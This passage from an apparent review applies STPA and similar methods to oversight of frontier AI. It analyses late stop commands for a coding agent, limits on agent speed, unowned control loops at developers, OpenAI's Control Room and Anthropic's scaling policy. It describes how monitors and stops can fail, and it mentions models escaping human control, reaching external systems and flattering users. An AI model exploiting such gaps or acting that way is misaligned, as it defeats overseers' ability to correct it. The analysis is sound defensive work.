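*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains that a complete description of an unsafe control action names the controller, the action, the type of fault, the context and the resulting hazard. The context usually matters most. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft much like the Mars Polar Lander, where disabling the thrusters is unsafe in the air but correct on the ground. Similarly, an analyst can't classify stopping an AI agent as safe or unsafe without specifying what the agent was doing at the time.

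For the coding agent, the analysis produced these entries:

| Controller and action | Unsafe if missing | Unsafe if given | Unsafe timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer stops the agent | It no longer responds to chat | It is working normally | After it has refused several commands, or before it is clearly unresponsive |
| Engineer gives chat commands | It is not doing the task as specified | It is working normally | After it has finished the task badly, or before it has finished processing |
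| Engineer changes permissions | It has more than the task needs | Its permissions are appropriate | After it has finished the task |
| Safety team stops the agent | It is producing harmful output | It is working normally | After it has produced harmful output |
| Safety team replaces output | The output is harmful | The output is normal | None listed |
| Agent writes code | The engineer has set a valid task | The code contains vulnerabilities or other harmful content | Before it has the full specification, or after an order to stop |
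| Agent runs shell commands | The task requires them | They go beyond the task | None listed |

The seven control actions yield 22 unsafe control actions in total, none of which concerns duration. This is reasonable for a command that only ends a program, but other systems can have duration faults. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists one for a similar company, in which a team keeps an AI system shut down long after investigating and fixing the problem.

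Some of the other gaps look like omissions. For example, the table has no entry for the safety team replacing a harmful output too late, after an engineer has already used it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a full application would produce more unsafe control actions than they present. The grid layout at least makes empty cells visible, so a second analyst can ask why they are empty.

### Four classes of cause

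A *loss scenario* explains why an unsafe control action might happen, or why a hazard might arise even though the controller acted correctly. Analysts can get stuck when building these scenarios because the possible causes seem endless. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal approach that gives beginners more guidance and lets reviewers look for gaps.

The approach leads the analyst round the control loop. Carlucci and colleagues used it to sort scenarios into four classes, which in the case of a stop command look like this:

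| Class | Where the fault lies | Example | General scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller has correct feedback but makes a bad decision | After months without trouble, the engineer stops checking the agent's work | 10 |
| 2 | The feedback is wrong, late or missing | The warning is buried in routine data | 9 |
| 3 | The decision is right, but the command isn't carried out | The command goes to a different copy of the agent | 7 |
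| 4 | The command arrives, but the process doesn't respond as expected | Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output | 9 |

The classes need different remedies. More training for the safety team might help with the first but would not stop a command from going to the wrong copy.

A language model generated about 250 candidate scenarios for the unsafe control actions, and the researchers say these scenarios were independently verified. That is an average of nearly three for each combination of the 22 unsafe actions and four classes. The scenarios were too specific to be useful for such a simple diagram, so a separate instance of the model grouped them into general patterns. The researchers report about 30 patterns, but their table contains 35.

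Using a language model greatly reduces the work in the most laborious step of STPA, but it can also skew which scenarios the analysts consider. Carlucci and colleagues therefore call the results candidates and do not claim that the list is complete. A developer should be especially careful about using its own model for this step. The model would then help set the criteria the developer uses to judge it, which is close to one of the eight hazards.

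The researchers did not rank the scenarios by likelihood or severity. They had no incident histories or monitoring volumes to base a ranking on, and thought that numbers drawn from public documents would look more reliable than they were. A developer can therefore use STPA to learn that a late stop is possible and how it might happen, but somebody inside the company has to find out how often it does.

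### A stop command that comes too late

The safety team's late stop shows how the steps fit together. Suppose that an engineer asks the agent to repair a failing test, and at 10:00 the agent starts editing settings that other teams share. An automated monitor notices and places an alert in a queue. A member of the safety team opens it at 10:20 and sees at once that the agent should stop. Company procedure requires a manager's approval, which takes nine minutes, and the command takes another minute to work. The agent stops at 10:30. (The case and its times are invented for illustration.)

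Carlucci and colleagues link this unsafe control action to four of their general scenarios, and all four can occur in the example. Feedback was delayed because the alert waited in a queue. It may have waited partly because it was hidden among many routine alerts. The approval procedure then added a delay after the team member had made the right decision. Automated systems may also have copied the new settings elsewhere at 10:05, in which case the damage continues after the agent has stopped.

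As in the English reactor accident, every part worked as intended, so failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that lists the ways each component can fail, could easily miss the problem. Carlucci and colleagues also considered estimating the probability of each step toward a loss of control. They rejected this because there is no accepted way to divide such an event into steps, and there has been no catastrophic case to estimate frequencies from.

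Each cause suggests its own safety requirement. The company could let the person on duty stop an agent first and justify it afterwards. It could send urgent alerts straight to a person and reduce the false alarms that distract from them. It could also keep the agent's changes from spreading until somebody has checked them, and prepare a way to reverse any that do.

Quicker stops would probably mean more mistaken ones, and a mistaken stop is also on the list of unsafe control actions. It can interrupt an operation halfway and leave a system corrupted, and it can make colleagues less willing to obey the next stop command. A pause that the safety team could lift would do less harm, but in this control structure the team can only end the agent's run or replace its output. Only the engineer can change permissions. A developer that wanted its safety team to act quickly on weak evidence would benefit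 from giving the team a milder option.

### From delay to a speed limit

If an agent takes *r* actions per second and stops *D* seconds after its first harmful action, it takes about *N = r × D* actions in that time. At one action every ten seconds and a total delay of 30 minutes (1,800 seconds), *N* is 180. These numbers, and the ones that follow, are illustrative.

In the example above, removing the manager's approval would cut the delay to 21 minutes and the number of actions to 126. Delivering the alert instantly would cut them to ten minutes and 60 actions. Neither change would be enough if the agent could do serious damage in its first twenty actions.

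The company therefore needs to know how many actions it can tolerate. Call this number *n*, the number of actions the agent can take before it does something that the company cannot reverse. The constraint is then *r × D < n*, and the company can meet it from either side:

- The total delay must be shorter than *n / r*. If *n* is 12 and the agent acts every ten seconds, the company has less than two minutes to detect the problem, decide and stop the agent.
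- The agent's speed must be lower than *n / D*. If the delay remains 30 minutes, the agent must take more than 150 seconds over each action, which makes it at least fifteen times slower.

Carlucci and colleagues word their constraint more loosely. They require the delay in oversight to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which taken literally compares a length of time with a speed. The intent is clear, but a developer couldn't test the constraint without a number such as *n*. Their table of unsafe control actions also links the safety team's late stop to three hazards, but not to the one about agents that outpace their overseers, which is surely the most relevant of the eight. This omission suggests that the table's links need checking as well as its entries.

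A fifteenfold slowdown would remove much of the reason for using an agent, so most companies would look for a less drastic option. If the agent outpaces its overseers, the researchers' backup constraint lets the company either slow it down or hold its outputs until the overseers catch up. The constraint covers only safety-relevant actions. If one action in twenty reaches beyond the sandbox, the company could let the agent work at full speed inside it and hold only nine of the 180 actions for review. Somebody would still have to decide which actions are safety-relevant, which can be hard. In one of the general scenarios, a change is harmless alone but creates a vulnerability when combined with what is already in the system.

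The figure of 180 may also be too low. In Carlucci and colleagues' scenario, the half hour runs from the end of an interaction until a person reviews it, but some agents work for hours or a whole day at a time. If an agent goes wrong one hour into a four-hour task and the monitor examines only finished sessions, the agent takes another 1,080 actions before the half hour begins, and by then it may no longer be running. Fifty agents with the same fault would take 9,000 actions in 30 minutes. For agents like these, a check that blocks a dangerous action beforehand is more useful than a faster alarm.

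Overseers who cannot react in time can also try to act early. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* that this requires prediction, and that people may be poor at predicting a fast, complex AI system. Limits set in advance, such as restricted permissions, don't require predicting exactly what an agent will do next.

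### Causes that analysts might overlook

Analysts using STPA know where to look for causes, but they still have to recognise them. Other applications of STPA to AI have mostly widened the range of causes and losses that analysts consider.

Rismani and colleagues studied three systems, all much narrower than a current coding agent. One was a statistical model in the Netherlands for warning clinicians about sepsis in premature babies. Another, in Canada, learned by trial and error how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes. The third case was text-to-image tools that artists use to make storyboards. The lead researcher met the insulin system's developers monthly for eight months. She studied the image tools through eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen participants.

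The losses in these cases extended well beyond injury to patients' privacy, comfort and autonomy, and to artists' creativity. The researchers also found that a system's place in the control structure could change without any change to its software. The sepsis model is meant to advise physicians, who make the decisions. But if a hospital requires physicians to follow the model's alerts, the model constrains them and becomes a controller. An analyst who relies on the product description will miss this change.

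They also found missing feedback. Teams that build models often use data that other people collected earlier for another purpose, and have no way to tell those people about problems. Another recurring cause was that a system's abilities changed, through retraining, updates or wider use, while the safeguards stayed the same. Conventional STPA usually deals with machines whose abilities are fixed. Because an AI system's abilities can change, a frontier developer has reason to repeat the analysis with each new model.

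Mylius analysed a system closer to the coding agent, an AI agent that did research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. Other researchers had already published a sketch of a *safety case* for this situation, meaning a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The sketch relied on technical safeguards and human checks. Mylius applied STPA and identified causes that the sketch had not made explicit.

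Several of the causes were organisational. The security team might detect a leak but delay the shutdown because the company was in a hurry to finish its research. The team might believe that closer monitoring was enough, or lack the authority to overrule research managers, and the managers might underestimate the damage. Other causes involved feedback, such as nobody checking whether a safeguard had worked.

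Carlucci and colleagues include a general scenario in which a controller knows the safe action but would face negative consequences for taking it. They link this scenario to a late stop by the engineer, but not to a late stop by the safety team. Mylius shows how the same pressure could delay the safety team, even if the company had a fast written procedure. A shorter approval process helps little if the person approving is also responsible for the deadline.

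It is less clear how much STPA itself contributed. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is a fairly easy test, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. No second team spent the same time brainstorming without STPA. The method may at least require little staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used it to study the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents. That trial concerned ordinary software, though, and an AI company would need to run its own.

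Barrett and colleagues tried to make the search less dependent on an analyst's imagination. They compiled a table of prompts about AI, arranged by the part of the control loop where a fault can occur:

| Part of the loop | Examples of prompts |
|---|---|
| The controller's decisions | Does the organisation depend on the AI too heavily to switch it off? Has it relaxed a rule because nothing has gone wrong yet? |
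| The controller's beliefs | Is the AI more capable than its tests showed, or less? Have conditions changed since the tests? |
| The controlled process | Could the AI rank its goals differently from the way its designers intended? |
| Commands and feedback | Could information arrive late, incomplete or altered? |

The prompts about beliefs cover both underestimating an AI system, which leads people to give it weak safeguards, and overestimating it, which leads them to rely on it for work it can't do. Analysts worried about powerful models might easily forget about overestimation.

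Barrett and colleagues tested the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats. They found the table easy to use, and many of its rows applied. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since they also wrote the prompts and invented the case.

The prompts cover a simple arrangement in which a person controls a process that includes an AI system already in operation. Barrett and colleagues left out interactions between AI agents, systems that improve themselves or change their own training, and systems with no single controller. They also left out people who use AI to help control something else, and the managers and regulators above the immediate controller.

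Frontier developers already have several of these arrangements. Carlucci and colleagues describe one in which agents work in parallel and share code and findings by design. Stopping one of those agents would not remove a bad result it had already passed to the others. An analyst working from a diagram with a single agent would have no reason to ask about this.

### Removing links instead

Analysts can also start from the flow of information and ask what happens when part of it disappears. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) does this for MILTON, an imaginary AI system that runs the roads of an Australian state in about 2050. MILTON has broad, human-like abilities and controls self-driving vehicles, road signs and surveillance systems, among other things. Its goals are to make road transport safe, efficient, and environmentally and economically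 sustainable.

The researchers drew three networks. One connected five main tasks, such as monitoring the roads and managing public relations. Another connected 33 *agents* (people, organisations and machines, from cyclists and police to phone apps). The third contained 41 kinds of information, such as traffic conditions and crash data. They combined the networks to show which information should pass along each link, then removed the links one at a time. For example, if crash and injury data doesn't reach the task of running MILTON, the system cannot learn from accidents and the roads stay dangerous.

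The team found 363 risks with this "broken links" technique, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. One analyst did the initial work, a second reviewed it, and the rest of the team revised it. Many risks fell into more than one category. About half (183) affected safety and 132 affected efficiency, as expected from MILTON's goals. The team also found 73 that concerned public relations and 21 that concerned MILTON removing itself from human control.

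This technique can reveal losses that the analyst didn't think of at the start. In STPA, the analyst chooses the losses first, and a team of road engineers might never think to list public trust. McLean and colleagues identified it by following the links between tasks. Managing public relations was connected to every other task, and poor communication could lead the public to reject the system or even have it removed.

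An analyst applying the technique to the coding agent would quickly see what happens if the monitor's alert never reaches the safety team. The technique would be less useful for the rest of the late-stop example, in which every message arrived but a queue and an approval procedure caused a delay. STPA is more likely to find such a delay because it requires the analyst to consider the timing of every control action. But removing links is easier to do mechanically, and an analyst can begin without deciding who controls whom. That could be an advantage where authority is unclear or divided, as it often is between developers and the firms that build on their models.

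The two methods overlap somewhat, since McLean and colleagues based their networks partly on an existing STAMP control structure of Australian road transport. They found 363 risks, but that total depends largely on how many links they drew and how many kinds of information they assigned to each, so it doesn't show that they searched more thoroughly than the researchers who listed 22 unsafe control actions. Similarly, the number of STPA scenarios fell from about 250 to 35 when a language model grouped them differently.

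## Which control loops are missing inside AI developers?

In the example of the late stop command, Carlucci and colleagues assumed that a safety team exists and is allowed to stop an agent. An analysis of unsafe control actions depends on such assumptions, so it helps to check first whether someone is responsible for each job in the control structure. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) can be used to check this from a written description.

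Fleming (2015) developed STECA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to uncover hazardous scenarios and undocumented assumptions while a system is still an idea. At that stage, engineers have no parts to examine, only a *concept of operations*, a document that explains in general terms how people and machines will run the system.

The analyst breaks this document into control loops and looks for missing pieces. Suppose that, under a chemical plant's plans, the inlet valve is closed whenever a tank is too full. The plans include a control action (closing the valve) and a controlled process (filling the tank), but no controller to close the valve and no gauge to measure the level. The analyst also checks whether someone holds each safety responsibility and whether controllers who act on the same process coordinate.

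### From public documents to a table

Frontier developers don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic developer. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports, *system cards* (developers' published accounts of how a model behaved in tests), California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. They turned the result into a table of 21 control relationships with 15 controllers. Five controllers are AI systems, such as a monitor that reads the coding agent's sessions. Four are infrastructure, such as the sandbox, and six are people or teams.

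A few simplified rows show how complete and incomplete loops look side by side:

| Control action | Controller | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny commands outside the permitted list | Staff approvers | Queue of blocked commands |
| Review code before it enters the codebase | Human reviewers | The code, an AI reviewer's comments, test results |
| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | Absent |
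| Maintain the policy on what the model may access | Absent | Absent |
| Pause, restrict or reroute a model in use | Absent | Absent |

The researchers recorded whether the sources stated each element, implied it or left it out, and did not guess to fill gaps. They made an exception for practices so universal that nobody would assume they were absent just because a source didn't mention them, but still asked who configures and audits them. In a second pass, they compared the requirements from the table with research, journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and classed each requirement as met, violated or unknown.

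The first pass produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Public documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and code review. For example, OpenAI had reported that its monitor covered about 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic and led to roughly 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months. Most gaps in this area concern whether quantities match, such as whether reviewers have enough time for the volume of code. A more basic gap is that the table leaves open who receives the findings when a developer has an AI model search the records of past sessions for trouble.

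The documents are much thinner on who sets policies and who can change a decision to deploy a model.

### Actions without an owner

Carlucci and colleagues found no named controller for four actions: maintaining the policy on what a model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or rerouting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California requires by law both the incident reporting and the quarterly summaries that are part of the risk assessment.

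A missing owner matters more for some of these actions than for others. The legal department will surely send an incident report once the company knows it must. Deciding whether an event is reportable is harder, since it can depend on whether a model deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Safety staff could easily assume the lawyers are making this judgment while the lawyers wait for safety staff to raise the issue.

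The description of pausing is particularly vague. The generic developer can fall back on a weaker, trusted model or on people "if confidence in the primary system drops sufficiently", but the description doesn't specify whose confidence counts or how far it has to drop.

The researchers found a similar gap in the tools that enforce limits. Public documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, sandboxes, and automated tests that flag risky changes to security-relevant code, but they don't identify who writes the policy that each tool enforces. A tool can enforce a bad policy perfectly, much as the computer at the English reactor followed its specification. If somebody puts a dangerous command on the permitted list, the tool will allow it every time. The list needs an owner who learns which exceptions staff have added and whether anyone still needs them.

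These two findings cover seven separate gaps rather than eight, because the access policy appears in both, as an action without an owner and as a tool without a policy author.

The table shows another weakness that Carlucci and colleagues don't include among their main patterns. The executive safety officer, the most senior controller in the table, makes decisions about scaling up models and about temporary use before an audit, but the table lists no feedback for either. Naming the person who makes these decisions achieves little if there is no arrangement for that person to learn the results.

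### Widening and narrowing use

Carlucci and colleagues report that the safety officer can widen a model's use by allowing temporary deployment before a full audit, but that no named controller has the matching authority to narrow it.

As worded, this claim contradicts another row of the paper's table, which gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict capability levels, training intensity, deployment scope". The power to restrict deployment scope lets the officer narrow a model's use.

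The table has a row for pausing, restricting or rerouting a model after the company has authorised its use, but lists no controller for it. It puts the officer's power to restrict under scaling decisions, which a company would normally make about a new or much improved model. The incident team's possible responses include reversing the damage, patching the monitoring and changing the training process, but not withdrawing the model. The safety team's stop command ends one run of an agent and leaves the model authorised.

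Suppose the officer lets engineers use a new model for a planned two weeks while the audit continues, and on the third day the monitors find a serious problem. The officer could probably withdraw the permission, since people who grant a temporary permission can usually end it. But the description includes no expiry date and no finding that would end the permission early. If the officer is away or the audit runs late, the model stays in use because nobody has acted.

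A developer could fix much of this by making each temporary permission expire unless somebody decides to renew it. Permissions would then narrow by default.

### Missing from the documents or from the company?

One objection to these findings is that a developer may have an owner for every action without saying so publicly. Companies seldom publish detailed organisation charts and have good reasons to keep some monitoring details confidential.

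OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after limited use revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. Somebody at OpenAI evidently had the authority to pause a model, even though the researchers found no named owner for it.

It is also hard to show that something is missing from a large collection of documents. The researchers used a language model to help parse their description and check the sources, and they reviewed its output by hand. If they overlooked a sentence about a controller in a long system card, that controller would appear to be missing.

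Combining several companies into one generic developer causes the opposite problem. The generic developer's safety officer resembles Anthropic's, while the half-hour delay before human review comes from OpenAI. If one company names an owner and another doesn't, the combined description can look complete, so a real developer might have more gaps in its documents than the table shows.

Carlucci and colleagues accept that the loops may exist in practice, but they argue that outsiders can't verify a loop nobody has described, and they count this as a finding. They ask developers either to disclose each missing element or to explain why the structure works without it. For sensitive operating data, they suggest publishing aggregate or redacted figures and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence.

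The reply is strongest where the law already imposes a duty. A regulator that relies on a company's risk assessment has good reason to ask who is responsible for it, and publishing a job title would help an attacker very little. But an unverifiable loop is only weak evidence of danger. A company could have excellent controls and poor documents, or the reverse, and readers can't tell which from the table.

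### Who can halt a model now

Since the researchers compiled their sources, developers have described their arrangements for halting models in more detail. OpenAI has published more about the mechanism, and Anthropic more about who decides.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, sets a default that teams should pause activity flagged by monitors unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives the team a clear duty and requires it to justify continuing. Half an hour is still a long time if the activity continues during the investigation.

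OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take three or four actions in that time. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, either raises an alert or pauses the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the system checks its permission and refuses.

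With this design, staff don't have to rely on the model to cooperate with its own shutdown. 凤凰网 adds that if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all the requests it controls until service returns. OpenAI's research depends on Control Room, so the company has a strong incentive to keep it working.

Some stops also have a definite trigger. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI trains models in an environment without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically.

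OpenAI has largely closed the gap around pausing for research jobs. It is less clear whether it has done so for a coding agent that staff use in their daily work, the case Carlucci and colleagues studied. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and the company presents Control Room as a system for research infrastructure.

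Stopping a job also differs from withdrawing a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for whole models, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process may suit a planned release, but it would be slow in an emergency.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. This stricter default would work like an expiring permission, because continuing would require a new justification. OpenAI still regards full safety cases, with the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

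Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can proceed. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the assessment.

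The policy is clearer about granting approval than about withdrawing it. The officer's listed duties do not include withdrawing approval, although the list is not exhaustive. The approval procedure also has no rule for when the officer and the chief executive disagree.

Anthropic's commitment to pause has become looser. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because it thought that a company pausing alone could leave less careful developers to set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. According to its change log, an April revision clarified that it also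 remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. That freedom gives outsiders no condition against which to check the company's decisions.

### Who assesses risks and reviews permissions

Anthropic now has identifiable people responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. Under its policy, staff experts assess the risks and draft a report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and the board and the trust receive it along with internal criticism. Anthropic commits to publishing such a report every three to six months. The reports cover internal models that pose much greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than earlier models did, which always includes models that carry out large-scale research with full autonomy.

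If, between reports, Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses much greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when the company reaches that conclusion, so staff might already have been using the model for some time.

The reports also have to discuss whether past decisions to deploy certain models internally still look reasonable in light of new information. This gives senior decision-makers some of the feedback missing from the table, though possibly months after the decision.

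The researchers used the February version of Anthropic's policy, which introduced the risk reports, so part of this gap may have closed before they looked for it. It is still unclear from the policy who is responsible for California's quarterly summaries, because Anthropic handles state legal requirements in separate compliance documents.

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar legal document, its Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. Carlucci and colleagues, whose paper appeared in June, do not list it among their sources. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI OpCo LLC manages the Californian requirements and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU. A regulator can learn from this which company to contact, but not which employee decides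 whether an incident is reportable.

Blockport also reports that OpenAI formally assesses the framework at least once a year, and that several senior leaders can propose changes to it, including OpenAI's top lawyer and the heads of safety systems and information security. This comes closer to identifying who writes a policy. But the framework is a general document, and the gap the researchers found was in working rules, such as which commands an agent may run without asking.

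Permissions have seen less visible progress. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems in August, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during a test. This control action narrowed what models could do, but permissions can expand again as staff request exceptions, so someone has to review them regularly.

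Anthropic's risk reports must discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards. A large expansion of a model's access would probably count, but a small one might not. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for its overall implementation, but it doesn't specifically assign anyone to review what each internal model may access.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers such a reviewer some guidance. It recommends asking whether an AI system needs a particular tool for its task and which actions the tool would make possible, then limiting permissions to the minimum. It also recommends weighing the benefits of wider permissions against the risks. These questions are most useful if somebody asks them again whenever the task or the model changes, since a permission that was necessary before may no longer be needed.

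### After an employee's report

Employees can notice problems that monitors miss. At the generic developer, they can report worrying model behaviour through an internal chat channel, or policy breaches anonymously. An incident team then decides how thoroughly to investigate. Carlucci and colleagues found no channel for telling the employee what happened next, and an employee who hears nothing may not bother to report a second problem. They also note that Anthropic admitted it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

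Anthropic now describes most of the process for reporting possible violations of its scaling policy. Staff can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. The company commits to investigating promptly, correcting confirmed problems, keeping a record and protecting the employee from retaliation. An update published in March also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

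The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, whether or not the company has confirmed them. It must hear promptly about any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk. On paper, this closes the loop between employees and the board reasonably well.

The loop back to the employee is less complete, because the scaling policy includes no commitment to tell the person who reported a problem how the investigation ended. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send monthly updates to employees responsible for handling critical safety risks who report a danger internally.

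The procedure also covers only breaches of the policy. An engineer who sees an agent delete a colleague's files may have seen something dangerous even though nobody at the company broke a rule. A report about the agent would go to the incident team, and the scaling policy does not require the quarterly board updates to include it.

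## Which control loops are missing between developers, deployers, users and regulators?

An employee who reports a dangerous agent works for the same company as the people who can stop it. Outside the developer, whoever notices a problem and whoever can fix it usually belong to different organisations, and information has to cross from one to the other before anything changes. Five of these loops look especially weak:

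| Situation | Who sees it first | Whom they can tell | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to harm an outsider | The victim | Police, websites, courts | Police and websites; the developer only if someone identifies the model |
| A model fails inside another firm's product | Users and the deployer | Usually whoever sold the product | The deployer can withdraw the product, but only the developer can repair the model |
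| A developer has a serious incident | The developer | Regulators | The developer, and other developers if they hear about it |
| Someone misuses a model with published weights | The victim or a security agency | Other likely targets | The targets, by defending themselves |
| An unreleased model behaves dangerously | The developer's staff | Managers, the board, regulators | The developer |

### People who never used the system

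People harmed by somebody else's use of AI can't abandon the product or complain to its seller, as users can, yet they suffer most of the harm in public records. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video, recording who was harmed, the kind of harm, and what had gone wrong. The incidents came from two databases to which people submit cases for review. Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, classified the rest independently, and resolved every disagreement through discussion.

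Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not interacted with the AI system. Scammers defrauded companies by imitating their executives with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). Others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. Several magazines closed their online submission pages after AI-written work overwhelmed the editors. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40 per cent of the total. Hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact, contributed to 56.

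A developer can easily miss such incidents because the user is satisfied. A scammer whose fake voice works has no reason to complain, so the product would look fine in user ratings. The victim sees the harm but may not know which model produced the voice. Li and colleagues conclude that outside bodies will probably have to reward or enforce better protection for third parties, since developers have little incentive to provide it.

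Their figures describe what people report, which may differ a great deal from how often harm occurs. Deepfakes may be reported more often because they are sensational and easy to understand. Secret use of AI at work and faults that developers find in their own tests seldom reach a public database. Both databases treat an incident as a single event, so gradual harms, such as a decline in critical thinking, hardly appear. When a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down, they classified the case as though the decision had been wrong.

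Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analysed 639 AI incidents and found the opposite pattern, with most harming the person who used the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, since the earlier set included many kinds of AI. This is plausible, given how many of Li and colleagues' cases involved deepfakes. But Velázquez and colleagues classified their incidents automatically, using language models, so some of the difference may come from the method.

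### What deployers and developers need from each other

A deployer can complain to its supplier but often lacks the knowledge to judge what went wrong. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" work on the safety of a general model from "downstream" work on a product in its setting. Traditional safety engineering is downstream. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force around frail residents, while in a factory the main protection may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. Frontier developers work mostly upstream. They test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, without knowing where customers will use it.

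Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know how it will be used. A safety standard for cars allows this, but McDermid and colleagues consider it difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A frontier model has far more possible uses than a motor.

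The developer and the deployer therefore each hold part of the information needed for downstream safety analysis, which has to cover both how a system is designed and where people will use it. A hospital knows that its nurses have two minutes to check a note and that omitting an allergy could kill a patient. The developer may know how often the model omits details from long records and what changed in the latest version.

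Information about faults also tends to stop at the seller. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers reported problems with faulty products to retailers or service providers 81 per cent of the time, to manufacturers 26 per cent, and to government agencies 10 per cent. If users of AI products behave similarly, the firm that built the hospital's software will hear about most faults and the model's developer about far fewer.

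That matters because some faults are visible only in combined data. Suppose an update makes a model omit an allergy from one note in 10,000. A hospital that produces 500 notes a day would meet the fault about once every 20 days and could easily blame a careless nurse. Forty such hospitals would together meet it twice a day, and somebody who saw all their reports would soon suspect the model. (The numbers are illustrative.)

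Safety engineers call this a *common cause failure*, in which one underlying fault affects several systems at about the same time. Developers can introduce one by accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial but combined badly. Deployers have even less information and can't readily tell whether such a change comes from the model, their own instructions or their own data.

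The records needed to trace a fault are split between developer, deployer and user. The developer may hold the model's reasoning and change history, the deployer may hold the software that connects the model to its tools, and the user may hold the details of accounts and permissions. Some records are kept only briefly or not at all. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A hospital has good reasons to want such an agreement, but the developer then can't review what its model did there.

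Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a log of changes for every model version and show it to investigators on request. Sending deployers a shorter log with each update would help them know what to retest. Deployers could in turn report faults with the conversation identifiers that let developers find the relevant records. The state frontier laws require nothing of deployers, so in the United States this exchange depends largely on the terms of each contract.

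### What a regulator would learn from a report

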